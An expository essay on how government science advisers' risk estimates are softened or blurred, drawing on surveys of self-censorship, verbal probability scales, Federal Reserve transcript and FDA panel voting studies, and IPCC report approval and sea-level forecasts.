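The best-known surveys of American government scientists come from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that campaigns against political interference in science. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) analysed a survey that the group ran with Iowa State University in early 2018. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 31% of respondents said they had avoided working on climate change or using the phrase without being told to. The figure was 26% in three agencies of the Interior Department, 16% at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and 5% at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

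Fear of retaliation differed just as much between agencies. The share of EPA respondents who said they could not voice concerns about the agency's work without fearing retaliation rose from 24% in 2015 to 44% in 2018. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the share fell from 36% in 2006 to 22% in 2018, and many FDA scientists praised their commissioner. Respondents generally trusted their direct supervisors. In each of the five agencies or groups of agencies that Goldman and colleagues compared, between 64% and 74% said their supervisor supported scientists who took defensible but contentious positions. Respondents were more worried about political appointees, which suggests that the pressure on a report may be greatest near the top of the reporting chain.

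The group repeated the survey in 2022, under President Biden, and published the results in *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023). Morale had improved, and the share of EPA respondents who thought political interests hindered science-based decisions had fallen from 83% to 48%. But respondents in the six agencies were about as likely as before to say that someone had asked or told them to leave politically contentious words out of their scientific work.

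| Agency | Asked or told to omit words, 2018 | Asked or told to omit words, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | 30% | 36% |
| EPA | 37% | 31% |
| FDA | 14% | 25% |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 29% | 25% |
| NOAA | 16% | 21% |
| Department of Agriculture | 23% | 15% |

In 2022, 23% also said that they had censored themselves without being told to. Pressure over wording therefore occurs under presidents of both parties. Some of it may be sensible, if a neutral term carries the same information and is more likely to be heard.

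Only 6.7% of the scientists invited answered the 2018 survey, and 3.9% answered the 2022 survey. The 401 who reported self-censorship in 2022 were less than 1% of those invited. The percentages may be too high if people with grievances were keener to reply, or too low if frightened people stayed away. Agency officials told some scientists at the EPA, NOAA and the Fish and Wildlife Service not to take part in the 2018 survey. Goldman and colleagues warned against treating their respondents as representative of federal scientists.

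A more recent survey drew respondents from the whole US civil service, not just its scientists. The government cancelled its annual survey of federal employees in August 2025, so the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service ran its own late that year. Only 22.5% of the 11,083 respondents were confident that they could report a suspected violation of a law or rule without retribution. This figure can't be compared directly with the official surveys because the methods differed. The Partnership's president told Military Times that the employees who had already left were probably even more demoralised.

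The American Society of Naturalists' *2026 July Survey* (2026) went to members of scientific societies in ecology, evolution and marine science. Of the 977 people whose answers the society used, 51% reported a chilling effect on free speech, but only about 6% worked or had recently worked for the federal government. In June 2026 President Trump ordered about 8,000 government posts to be reclassified, which makes their holders easier to dismiss. As many as 816 of these posts support science and related work, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New UCS Rapid Analysis Highlights Further Damage to Federal Science* (2026), and the people who hold them now take a greater risk when they give unwelcome advice.

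The group also counts what it calls attacks on science, and recorded 326 from 2001 to 2024 and another 574 from January 2025 to June 2026, according to its *Advancing the Scientific Integrity Act* (2026). The count is a poor measure of how often advisers hold back, because the group decides what to include and counts staff cuts and funding restrictions as well as the editing of documents.

Scientists may censor themselves even when nobody carries out a threat. In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) studied researchers after critics had publicly attacked their government grants as a waste of money. The funding agency defended every grant and withdrew none, but about half of the 82 survey respondents said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant proposals, and a quarter had dropped entire topics.

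These surveys all leave out the most important fact about advice on catastrophic risks: whether the scientists told officials how likely they thought a disaster was. A scientist who takes "climate change" out of a report's title may still give the minister an accurate forecast, and a minister may misunderstand the wording of a forecast even when the scientist has censored nothing.

### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

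Early in 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, to assess a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. Brigadier General David Gray, who led the review, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that his team had put the chance of success at about 30%. The report gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success", without a number. Gray meant that the chances were not very good, but the phrase sounded more like an endorsement. The exiles landed in April, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days.

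The disaster had causes other than the wording. The Joint Chiefs had assessed a landing near the town of Trinidad, and the CIA later moved it to the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy might not have cancelled the operation even if he had read "30%". Gray also gave his account long after the failure, when he had a reason to remember being doubtful. But a reader could easily have taken "a fair chance" to mean 60%, since the phrase didn't indicate a lower figure.

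Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, had made the same discovery ten years earlier. In a 1951 estimate, his office called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When an official asked him what that meant, Kent said about 65%. The official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what they had meant by it, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

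Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, proposed that analysts use a few fixed phrases, each with a numerical meaning.

| Kent's phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87% to 99% |
| Probable | 63% to 87% |
| Chances about even | 40% to 60% |
| Probably not | 20% to 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2% to 12% |

On this scale, Gray's team would have written that the invasion would "probably not" succeed. Kent's phrases are less useful for rare catastrophes because the lowest band goes down only to 2%. He had no phrase to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, although a government might spend heavily to prevent the first and ignore the second.

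Many of Kent's colleagues disliked the idea, and the CIA's introduction to the essay notes that his efforts "did not prevail". In the same period, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and its near equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. US intelligence agencies now have an official scale, set by a 2015 directive, on which "unlikely" means 20% to 45%.

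### What readers understand by "unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports are reviewed by governments as well as scientists, has its own scale, on which "unlikely" means 0% to 33% and "very unlikely" means 0% to 10%. A climate scientist using this scale can therefore call a 5% risk "unlikely", whereas an American intelligence analyst would need a stronger phrase.

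The word "unlikely" can describe a risk of 1% or 30%, so a minister who reads that an accident is "unlikely" cannot tell whether preventing it is worth the money. For example, a safety programme might cost £5 billion and prevent an accident that would cost £100 billion. If the risk is 1%, the programme saves £1 billion on average, a fifth of its cost. If the risk is 30%, it saves £30 billion on average, six times its cost.

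In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Broomell and Por asked volunteers what probabilities were conveyed by sentences from an IPCC report. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". The answers also varied widely, partly according to readers' politics and their views on climate change. Readers understood the terms better when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages in a 2014 study.

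Because of the drift towards 50%, vague words can make an unlikely danger sound more likely. A reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 15% when the adviser meant 2%. This could partly offset the toning down of warnings in a reporting chain, but only by luck. Vague words also let officials keep the opinions they started with, since a reader who already thinks the danger is exaggerated may take "very unlikely" to mean almost zero.

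Even if everyone agreed on what the words meant, sorting forecasts into a few categories would lose information. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues measured this loss in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament in which volunteers gave numerical probabilities for political events around the world. They rounded the forecasts to match common verbal categories, including those that American intelligence analysts use. Rounding consistently reduced accuracy, most of all for the best forecasters.

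Rounding makes forecasts of small risks much less accurate. One common scoring rule penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who correctly gives a 1% chance has an average penalty of 0.0099. If an editor replaces her figure with 16.5%, the middle of the IPCC's "unlikely" range, the average penalty more than triples, to 0.034. For an event with a true chance of 30%, the same replacement raises the penalty by only about 9%.

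### Whether numbers give false precision

Many advisers object to stating probabilities as numbers because a number looks like a measurement. A specialist who says that the risk is 12% might have said 8% or 15% a day later, and an official who doesn't know this may put too much weight on the figure. A vague phrase at least sounds like a judgement. The objection is strongest for events that have never happened, because there are no past cases to count.

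The tournament results partly answer this objection. Rounding the forecasts made them less accurate, which wouldn't have happened if the exact figures had been guesswork. But most tournament questions had answers within months, so the forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Specialists in rare disasters get no such feedback. The results support telling a minister whether a risk is nearer 1% or 30%, but they don't show that an estimate of 1.3% is more useful than "about 1%".

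*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) used survey experiments with national security professionals to test how numerical probabilities affect decisions. Reading numerical assessments made participants less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This is evidence against the worry that numbers create an illusion of certainty and make readers quicker to act. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, asking for numbers made them more overconfident, especially those whose judgement was poor.

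An adviser can also give a number without hiding her doubts by including a range. "About 10%, but it could be anywhere from 2% to 30%" is more honest than either "10%" or "a real possibility", and it shows the official how much further research might change the estimate. But a busy civil servant summarising the advice may well cut the range first.

### From volunteers to senior advisers

The findings about words apply most directly to senior advisers. Kent's colleagues were experienced analysts who had written the disputed phrase themselves, Gray was a general advising a president, and the participants in the 2017 experiments worked in national security. Unlike a volunteer reading one sentence on a screen, a minister can ask what "unlikely" means, but he has no reason to ask if he thinks he already knows.

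The experiments on bad news are a weaker guide to how advisers behave. Chief scientists know that giving bad news is part of their job, so they can prepare for it, and they may have been promoted for doing it well. But they also deal with the same minister for years and can lose their access to him, a pressure that Rosen and Tesser deliberately left out. The effect probably runs in the same direction among advisers, but we can't estimate its size in a cabinet office from experiments on students.

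Senior advisers also receive estimates through a reporting chain, so the estimate an adviser gives a minister may already have been lowered at four levels below her. Estimates may have shrunk this way at NASA, where managers put the risk of losing a space shuttle far below some engineers' estimates. If a specialist believes a risk is 20% but the adviser is told 8%, the minister will hear 8% even if the adviser is completely candid.

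## Rule changes as tests: does publicity make expert committees conform?

A change in a committee's rules can provide better evidence about conformity than laboratory experiments, in which volunteers risk little by speaking up, or surveys, which record only what government scientists say about themselves. Researchers can compare what real experts said about the same kind of question before and after the change. The US Federal Reserve and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both made such changes and kept word-for-word records of their meetings. Federal Reserve officials learned that the public would one day read what they said. FDA advisers already worked in public, but a new rule stopped them from seeing one another's votes before casting their own.

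### How Federal Reserve officials lost their privacy

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the Federal Reserve's seven governors in Washington and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 vote at a time: the governors, the president of the New York bank and four of the other 11 presidents, who take turns.

From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but kept a typed transcript of every meeting. According to Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, most members learned of the transcripts in October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would turn the record into "a sterile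 set of bland pronouncements". The Federal Reserve nevertheless soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended this to new ones.

Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they knew outsiders would read it. Outside pressure led to the rule change, which surprised most members, so a shift in their debates is unlikely to have caused it. Because the transcripts were released after five years, they could affect a member's long-term reputation but hardly the next day's markets.

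### Why experts might hide a disagreement

In *On Committees of Experts*, a working paper for their 2007 article, Visser and Swank (2005) explained why a committee might want to present a united front. In their model, members want to make the right decision and to look competent. Competent members always read the evidence correctly, so they never disagree with each other. A visible disagreement therefore proves that at least one member is not competent.

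Suppose a committee has two members, each with a 50% chance of being competent, and incompetent members do no better than a coin toss. Outsiders who see the two agree will raise their estimate that each is competent to 60%, while outsiders who see a disagreement will lower it to 33%. So both members gain from hiding a disagreement, even the one whose view prevailed.

Meeting in private does not solve the problem, because outsiders may suspect a disagreement from the decision itself. If a risky project deserves approval only when both members think it will succeed, outsiders can infer from an approval that they agreed, which raises the estimate to 60%. A rejection may mean that they disagreed, which lowers it to 45%. Members who care enough about their reputations will sometimes approve a project that one of them thinks will fail. Visser and Swank compared this with the Bay of Pigs invasion.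 Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's advisers, admitted that he had hesitated to object in meetings because a college professor might seem presumptuous contradicting the heads of major government institutions. Deference to rank could also explain his hesitation.

Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, summarise Andrea Prat's 2005 model of a single expert. In the model, the person relying on the expert always benefits from seeing the consequences of a decision but may be worse off for seeing the decision itself. An expert whose decisions are visible has a reason to ignore her own information and do what people expect a competent expert to do.

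Publicity can also make experts take contrarian positions more often. Hansen and colleagues cite a 2007 model by Gilat Levy in which it has this effect on committee members who know how competent they are. Whether publicity increases conformity or disagreement therefore depends partly on how well experts know their own ability. Few specialists in rare disasters can know theirs, so these models suggest that publicity is more likely to make them conform.

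Laboratory experiments support some of these predictions. According to *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024), Fehrler and Hughes (2018) found that groups of participants who cared about their reputations made worse decisions in the open than in secret, because openness discouraged them from sharing information freely and made them unwilling to change their minds. Renes and Visser tested the united-front model on two-person committees, with other participants judging the members' ability. The judges did rate committees more highly when they chose the risky project. But committees whose pay depended on these ratings were no more likely to choose it against the evidence than committees whose pay did not. About half the members whose pay depended on the ratings also made statements to the judges that varied with what they had seen, although the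 model predicted that these statements would reveal nothing.

### Fewer objections after 1993

The committee published its votes long before it published its transcripts, and members often voted for proposals they had objected to in discussion. *The FOMC* (Meade 2005) reports, in corrected figures for 1989 to 1997, that voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time but dissented in only 7.5% of official votes. Members without a vote voiced disagreement 19.3% of the time. This difference doesn't prove that having a vote makes people cautious, because all the governors vote, so the non-voters are all regional presidents.

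Disagreements of this kind are often about facts. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), members who seem more tolerant of inflation than their colleagues often believe that reducing it would put more people out of work. When members vote unanimously, the public can therefore fail to learn that their forecasts differ.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used Meade's data on 72 meetings to compare spoken disagreement before and after members learned of the transcripts. They found that members became less willing to disagree with the chairman. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, give counts for voting members from the same data. Their counts leave out 1993 because it is hard to tell at which meeting members knew that their words would become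 public.

| Voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken disagreements with the chairman | 48 | 27 |
| of which by governors | 17 | 5 |
| of which by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Official votes against | 35 | 13 |

Spoken disagreement fell from about 15% of opinions to about 8%. Even in the earlier period, members who objected aloud then voted for the chairman's rate in 27 of the 48 cases.

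Comparing two periods can't rule out that members had less to disagree about after 1993. To check this, Swank and colleagues counted the meetings at which the committee departed from the course it had signalled at the previous meeting. They found five in the earlier period and eight in the later one. By this crude measure, policy does not seem to have become more predictable.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, used a stronger test by comparing governors with regional presidents, who attended the same meetings and faced the same national economy. They studied 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008 and counted a member as disagreeing if he proposed a rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chair's. After the change, disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points among governors, from 29%, and by about 4 points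 among presidents. A calmer economy might have reduced disagreement in both groups, but it is less likely to explain the six-point difference between them. Since publicity affected the presidents too, the difference measures only how much more it affected the governors.

### More preparation and more conformity

Hansen and colleagues studied how members spoke as well as whether they objected. They used a computer model to sort the words spoken at 149 meetings into topics, then measured how many topics each member covered, how often they spoke and how much they used numbers. After 1993, meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more quantitative.

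To separate the effect of publicity from changes in the economy, they compared new members with experienced ones. Outsiders know little about a newcomer's ability, so each recorded remark can help or harm his reputation more. If concern for reputation caused the changes in members' behavior, newcomers should have changed more than experienced members at the same meetings.

Publicity changed how newcomers behaved, but the effect differed between the two main parts of the meeting. In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare for weeks, newcomers used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics. In the discussion of where to set interest rates, which Greenspan opened by stating his own preference, they spoke less often, covered fewer topics and used less language of disagreement. Publicity seems to have made newcomers prepare better for the first discussion and conform more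 in the second.

Hansen and colleagues weighed these effects by measuring whose topics other members later took up. Newcomers gained influence after 1993, especially with Greenspan, which suggests the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. But influence on a debate is an indirect measure of useful information. Iaryczower and colleagues also doubted that effort was the main issue, because governors and presidents have large staffs to prepare them.

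Iaryczower and colleagues found a different benefit. Presidents tended to want higher interest rates than governors, and publicity narrowed the gap, apparently because members suppressed their usual leanings to look competent and unbiased. Morris had shown that an unbiased adviser's wish to look unbiased can destroy information, but here the wish to look unbiased seems to have improved advice by restraining members who did have biases. Iaryczower and colleagues estimated that publicity made correct recommendations more likely overall, with better recommendations in recessions outweighing worse ones in booms. They inferred correctness from a model in which the economy always needs either higher or lower rates, rather than observing it directly, so the finding depends on how good that model is.

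Publicity also seems to have made some members more attentive to their home regions. After 1993, presidents were more likely to favour lower interest rates when unemployment in their own region was above the national average. They may have been addressing future readers at home as well as their colleagues.

### Arguments that moved to another room

Greenspan had predicted that publicity would lead to private talks before the meetings, and some of the missing disagreement may have moved there. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that governors spoke more freely at a board meeting the day before and came to the recorded meeting with prepared speeches. Regional presidents did not attend the board meeting, which could explain why their recorded objections fell less than the governors' did.

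Meyer joined after the change, so his account cannot show whether these discussions were less common before it. The discussions also cannot explain everything, because Hansen and colleagues found stronger results among presidents alone, who had fewer chances to talk to Greenspan in private. But a drop in recorded objections doesn't necessarily mean that the chairman heard fewer of them. Confidential advice may have stayed candid while the public record became blander.

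Swank and colleagues argued that when private meetings before the public one leave some experts out, the result is typically worse than under an entirely closed process, because a smaller group with less information may settle the matter before the others arrive. A government that opens its advisory committees to the public could therefore get advice that draws on fewer experts, without the transcript showing it.

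### Drug panels that stopped voting in turn

The FDA asks panels of outside experts for advice on its most difficult decisions about new drugs and medical devices. Until 2007, panel members usually voted aloud one after another, each giving reasons, so later voters knew what earlier ones had decided. From August 2007, members pressed electronic buttons at the same time and explained their votes only after hearing the result. The FDA made this change to stop members from copying earlier voters.

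*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used the change to estimate that about half of the experts were willing to herd, meaning to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only about 9% of the votes cast in turn were actually herd votes, presumably because earlier votes often agreed with the expert's own view or were too divided to change it. Even 9% can matter on a panel of a dozen people, since one changed vote can make a divided panel look unanimous.

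Chan and Markou studied the same reform in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, using transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from about 45% to 26%. When they allowed for differences in products, questions and panel membership, the fall was smaller, from about 45% to 32%.

They attributed just over half of this fall to better discussion. Members who expect to hear other people's votes and reasons before casting their own have less need to question them during the discussion. Once the panels voted simultaneously, discussions covered more varied subjects, members asked one another more questions by name, and quieter members did more of the talking. The new rule seems to have made experts' votes more independent and led them to share more of what they knew.

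The panels' advice also appears to have improved. Six of the 70 approved drugs that panels had recommended before the reform later left the market because of problems with safety or effectiveness, compared with 5 of the 145 recommended afterwards. Among drugs approved without the FDA's most serious type of warning, 14 of the 43 that panels considered before the reform later received one, compared with 6 of the 68 considered afterwards. Panels recommended 67% of drugs before the reform and 72% after, so the apparent improvement didn't come from rejecting more drugs.

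Safety problems had less time to emerge with newer drugs. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, the decline in new warnings remained, but the difference in withdrawals was no longer statistically significant. All the panels changed their voting method at once, so there was no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules during these years. Chan and Markou found similar results for unanimity and discussion in a narrower period around 2007, which makes a slow trend a less likely explanation, but they could not rule out every other cause.

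Evidence from one medical device panel doesn't fit simple herding. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined the panel's meetings from 1997 to 2005 that ended in split votes. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whereas herding would have put them in the majority. Some may have wanted to stand out, as in Levy's model, or they may have raised objections that nobody had yet mentioned. The study also excluded meetings with unanimous votes, where herding would have been most complete.

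### What secrecy can protect

Defenders of open meetings reply that privacy protects careless and biased advisers as well as candid ones. Outsiders who see only a united committee cannot tell which member ignored the evidence or repeated an industry's arguments. The increase in preparation at the Federal Reserve and the finding that publicity restrained members' biases both support this reply. The united-front model predicts that committees meeting in private may approve a risky project to hide their doubts, so it is not a good argument for secrecy either.

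The FDA kept its panels' votes public in 2007 partly because of the danger of biased advice. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, point to a strong belief that experts might collude with drug companies. A secret ballot would have protected members more from outside pressure, but it would also have made it harder to notice an expert who always voted for the same company. Simultaneous voting let members vote independently of one another while keeping each member's vote public.

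Whether openness helps may depend on what is wrong with the advisers. Renes and Visser cite a 2023 experiment by Mattozzi and Nakaguma in which committee members differed in both ability and bias. Whether openness or secrecy worked better depended on how ability and bias interacted. A government worried that outside interests have captured its advisers has a stronger case for openness than one whose advisers are honest but afraid of looking foolish.

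### From interest rates and drugs to rare catastrophes

Experts who set interest rates or review new drugs get far more feedback than those who estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. The Federal Reserve's committee meets about eight times a year and soon sees new figures on prices and jobs. Drug panels may wait years, but patients' experience eventually reveals many dangerous side effects. An adviser who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year may work for decades without an event that shows whether she was right.

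Prat's distinction between decisions and consequences suggests that publicity would be riskier in her case. Outsiders could read her forecast but would have almost no results to check it against, so they would probably judge her by how closely she agreed with other experts. A public record might still encourage her to prepare, because readers can spot a missing calculation or a poor argument. The Federal Reserve evidence makes both conformity and more careful preparation plausible, but their relative strength could be quite different for catastrophic risks.

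The findings about simultaneous voting may apply more directly, because they depend on whether experts know their colleagues' votes. A committee can control that even if it never learns whether its forecast was right. Committees could collect probabilities the same way, before anyone hears a colleague's number. This could matter a great deal to officials, who seem to give unanimous advice extra weight. The FDA followed its panels in 97.4% of cases when they were unanimous and 81.8% when they reached a majority recommendation, although the unanimous cases were probably also easier.

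Neither set of studies shows what the experts privately believed. The Federal Reserve transcripts record what members said to colleagues whose opinion of them mattered, even when they thought nobody else would read their words. A member who kept quiet both before and after 1993 would appear to have agreed throughout. The drug studies also miss the harm from excessive caution, because nobody can observe how a rejected drug would have performed on the market. Similarly, if governments act on a warning of catastrophe, nobody can observe what would have happened had they ignored it.

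## Climate science: assessment reports compared with experts' own estimates and with outcomes

The record in climate science includes evidence of what experts privately believe, which the Federal Reserve's transcripts and the drug panels' votes do not provide. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed the scientists who write the official assessments, and decades of measurements show how earlier forecasts turned out. If a forecast of sea-level rise was too low, the measurements alone cannot show whether scientists toned it down or nobody yet understood how fast ice sheets can shrink.

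### How the panel writes a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research for its member governments, which decide when to commission a report and approve its outline. Scientists in three working groups then write about the physical climate, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Under the IPCC's procedures (2018), experts review the first draft, and both experts and governments review the second. The scientists also draft a short summary for policymakers.

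According to the IPCC (2024), governments accept the full report without negotiating its wording. But they go through the summary line by line with the authors and must all agree on it. The authors check that each change is consistent with the full report. This is slow work. One night in March 2023, delegates sat until 2 am, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), even though the authors had taken much of the draft, often word for word, from the panel's earlier reports.

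*Governmental Approval* (De Pryck 2022) describes what happens when a government objects to a sentence. The report's authors explain the sentence or offer new wording. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they may talk to the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. A wider dispute goes to a "contact group" chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that fails too, the panel can record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or delete the sentence.

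Governments can hardly change a statement without the authors' consent, because the panel would face severe criticism if they did. Authors therefore have more power to block false statements than to preserve true ones, though they can threaten to resign. The philosopher John Broome, a lead author, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from a 2014 summary but became more cooperative when its authors made that threat.

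Governments also influence the text before the session starts. Authors learn from governments' written comments which statements will meet objections. De Pryck notes that this may lead to self-censorship, though some authors keep such statements and defend them. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on a lead author's experience, suggests that the drafting rounds help explain why the reports are hard to read, since writers may avoid clear statements after critical comments.

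### What governments take out

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts and final versions of eight summaries. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. In the summary on the effects of climate change, the researchers counted 886 changes, 598 of them made by the summary's authors before the approval session began. The changes were most often meant to improve clarity or scientific rigour. Chris Field, a member of the research team, had helped to lead the IPCC, and outsiders might have classified some changes differently.

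The team also counted the words in several politically sensitive passages from the 2013 and 2014 summaries.

| Passage | Words in the draft | Words in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Observed warming | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent pause in warming | 54 | 128 |
| Total emissions and climate targets | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic effects | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation on emissions | 677 | 233 |
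| Box on the aims of the UN climate treaty (synthesis report) | 156 | 0 |

The extra words in a longer passage may be caveats, so added length doesn't necessarily make the passage stronger. But governments seem to have cut most where the text affected their negotiations with one another. The summary on limiting emissions also lost three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income.

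The passage on the "carbon budget" stayed in the summary despite strong opposition. The carbon budget is the idea that warming depends on all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, so any limit on warming also limits how much more countries can emit. According to *Changing climate change*, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage in 2013, and it was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The scientists who wrote the summary had heard rumours of the opposition and prepared for it.

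EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reported that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the message in 2023. Negotiation can clearly soften or remove statements about responsibility and policy. The evidence that it lowers estimates of physical danger is much weaker. In the best-known dispute about such an estimate, the scientists themselves made the cautious choice.

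### Sea level in the 2007 report

If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, seas would rise by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries or millennia. The panel had traditionally relied on computer models in which the ice changed slowly. But in the decade before the 2007 report, scientists observed parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than the models had indicated.

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes four ways the IPCC could have handled ice loss in the sea-level projections of its 2007 report. The panel could have used the old models with warnings attached, published several rough estimates, or presented its figures as a probable lower bound. Instead it assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the same rate, and did not try to forecast any acceleration. It projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100, with a note that this left out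 rapid changes in ice flow. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as 2 metres.

The glaciologist Richard Alley, a lead author, said many people had wanted the authors to extrapolate, but "we dug our heels in" because they did not know enough to give an answer. Several authors later told Brysse and colleagues that this was the best judgement possible at the time. The authors disclosed what they had left out, and nobody has shown that they secretly agreed on a higher figure.

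The published range still misled people, because it was lower than the one in the panel's 2001 report and journalists wrote that scientists had reduced their forecast. The panel could have written "at least 18 to 59 cm, plus an unknown amount from faster ice flow", which would have been just as cautious scientifically and harder to misread. The panel's 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of up to about 1 metre by 2100 under very high emissions, and did not rule out 2 metres.

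### Hansen on reticence

The NASA climate scientist James Hansen thought the problem went beyond one report. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) argued that caution was keeping experts from warning the public and officials of a grave danger. When carmakers sued California's air regulator, their lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed that seas would probably rise more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't think of one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets in his conversations and emails with scientists.

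Hansen suspected that giving warnings harmed scientists' careers. After the glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that West Antarctica's ice could disintegrate, Hansen noticed that scientists who called the paper alarmist seemed to gain authority. He also wrote that the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his research after he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels. These experiences fit the models in which an adviser loses trust by giving a warning, but Hansen admitted that the matter was subjective and that he could not see how to prove it.

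Hansen's best evidence that experts' private and public views differed concerns warming itself. In the late 1980s he told Congress that human-caused warming had begun, and colleagues criticised him at a conference in Massachusetts. Yet participants told the journalist Richard Kerr that most people there would say in a secret ballot that the warming was probably under way. One complained that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Nobody held the ballot, so Kerr's report shows only what some participants thought their colleagues believed. Warming had in fact begun, and if those participants were right about their colleagues, officials who relied on the public criticism would have thought the experts more doubtful than they were.

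Hansen's view of future sea level is harder to assess. He supposed that melting ice sheets would add 1 cm between 2005 and 2015, and that the amount added would double every decade. By 2025 the total would be 3 cm, compared with 2 cm if the rate stayed constant. By 2095 it would be about 5 metres, compared with 9 cm. The two forecasts are therefore hard to distinguish using early measurements. Hansen said he could not prove that the doubling time was right, but was confident that his example was far better than assuming a constant rate.

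In a 2008 reply on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, the glaciologist Tad Pfeffer wrote that it was reasonable to consider very high rates of sea-level rise, but he objected to presenting them as an established theory before anyone had tested them. An expert who shares Hansen's worry but is less confident in his estimate may stay silent without hiding anything.

### The side of least drama

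Brysse and colleagues proposed a broader explanation, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint and dispassion, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. This habit would make their forecasts too mild more often than too severe, whereas a fear of being wrong would make them avoid both kinds of error.

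One of their cases is a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA announced that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, after its scientists had found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical. No hole appeared, because the late winter was warmer than expected. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said that it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole did form in 2011, after an unusually long cold spell. The 1992 episode shows how a false alarm can make an organisation more cautious even when its scientists were right about the chemistry, but it doesn't show that NASA understated any later danger.

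The most direct evidence that advisers softened their views comes from two interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, thought that scientists' best guesses for many of the panel's climate scenarios were worse than the published figures. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to two of the panel's reports, said each report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. He thought that industry's attacks on the climate scientist Ben Santer after the 1995 report had made later authors more careful. These are informed opinions, but neither man produced a draft with a graver estimate than the published report.

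Brysse and colleagues also looked for the habit in a field without political pressure. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed dramatic. No industry stood to lose from the theory, so the resistance probably came from within science. Statistical conventions also encourage caution, since researchers usually demand strong evidence before accepting that an effect is real and worry less about missing one. That is a sensible way to build knowledge, but a government may suffer more from a missed danger than from a false alarm.

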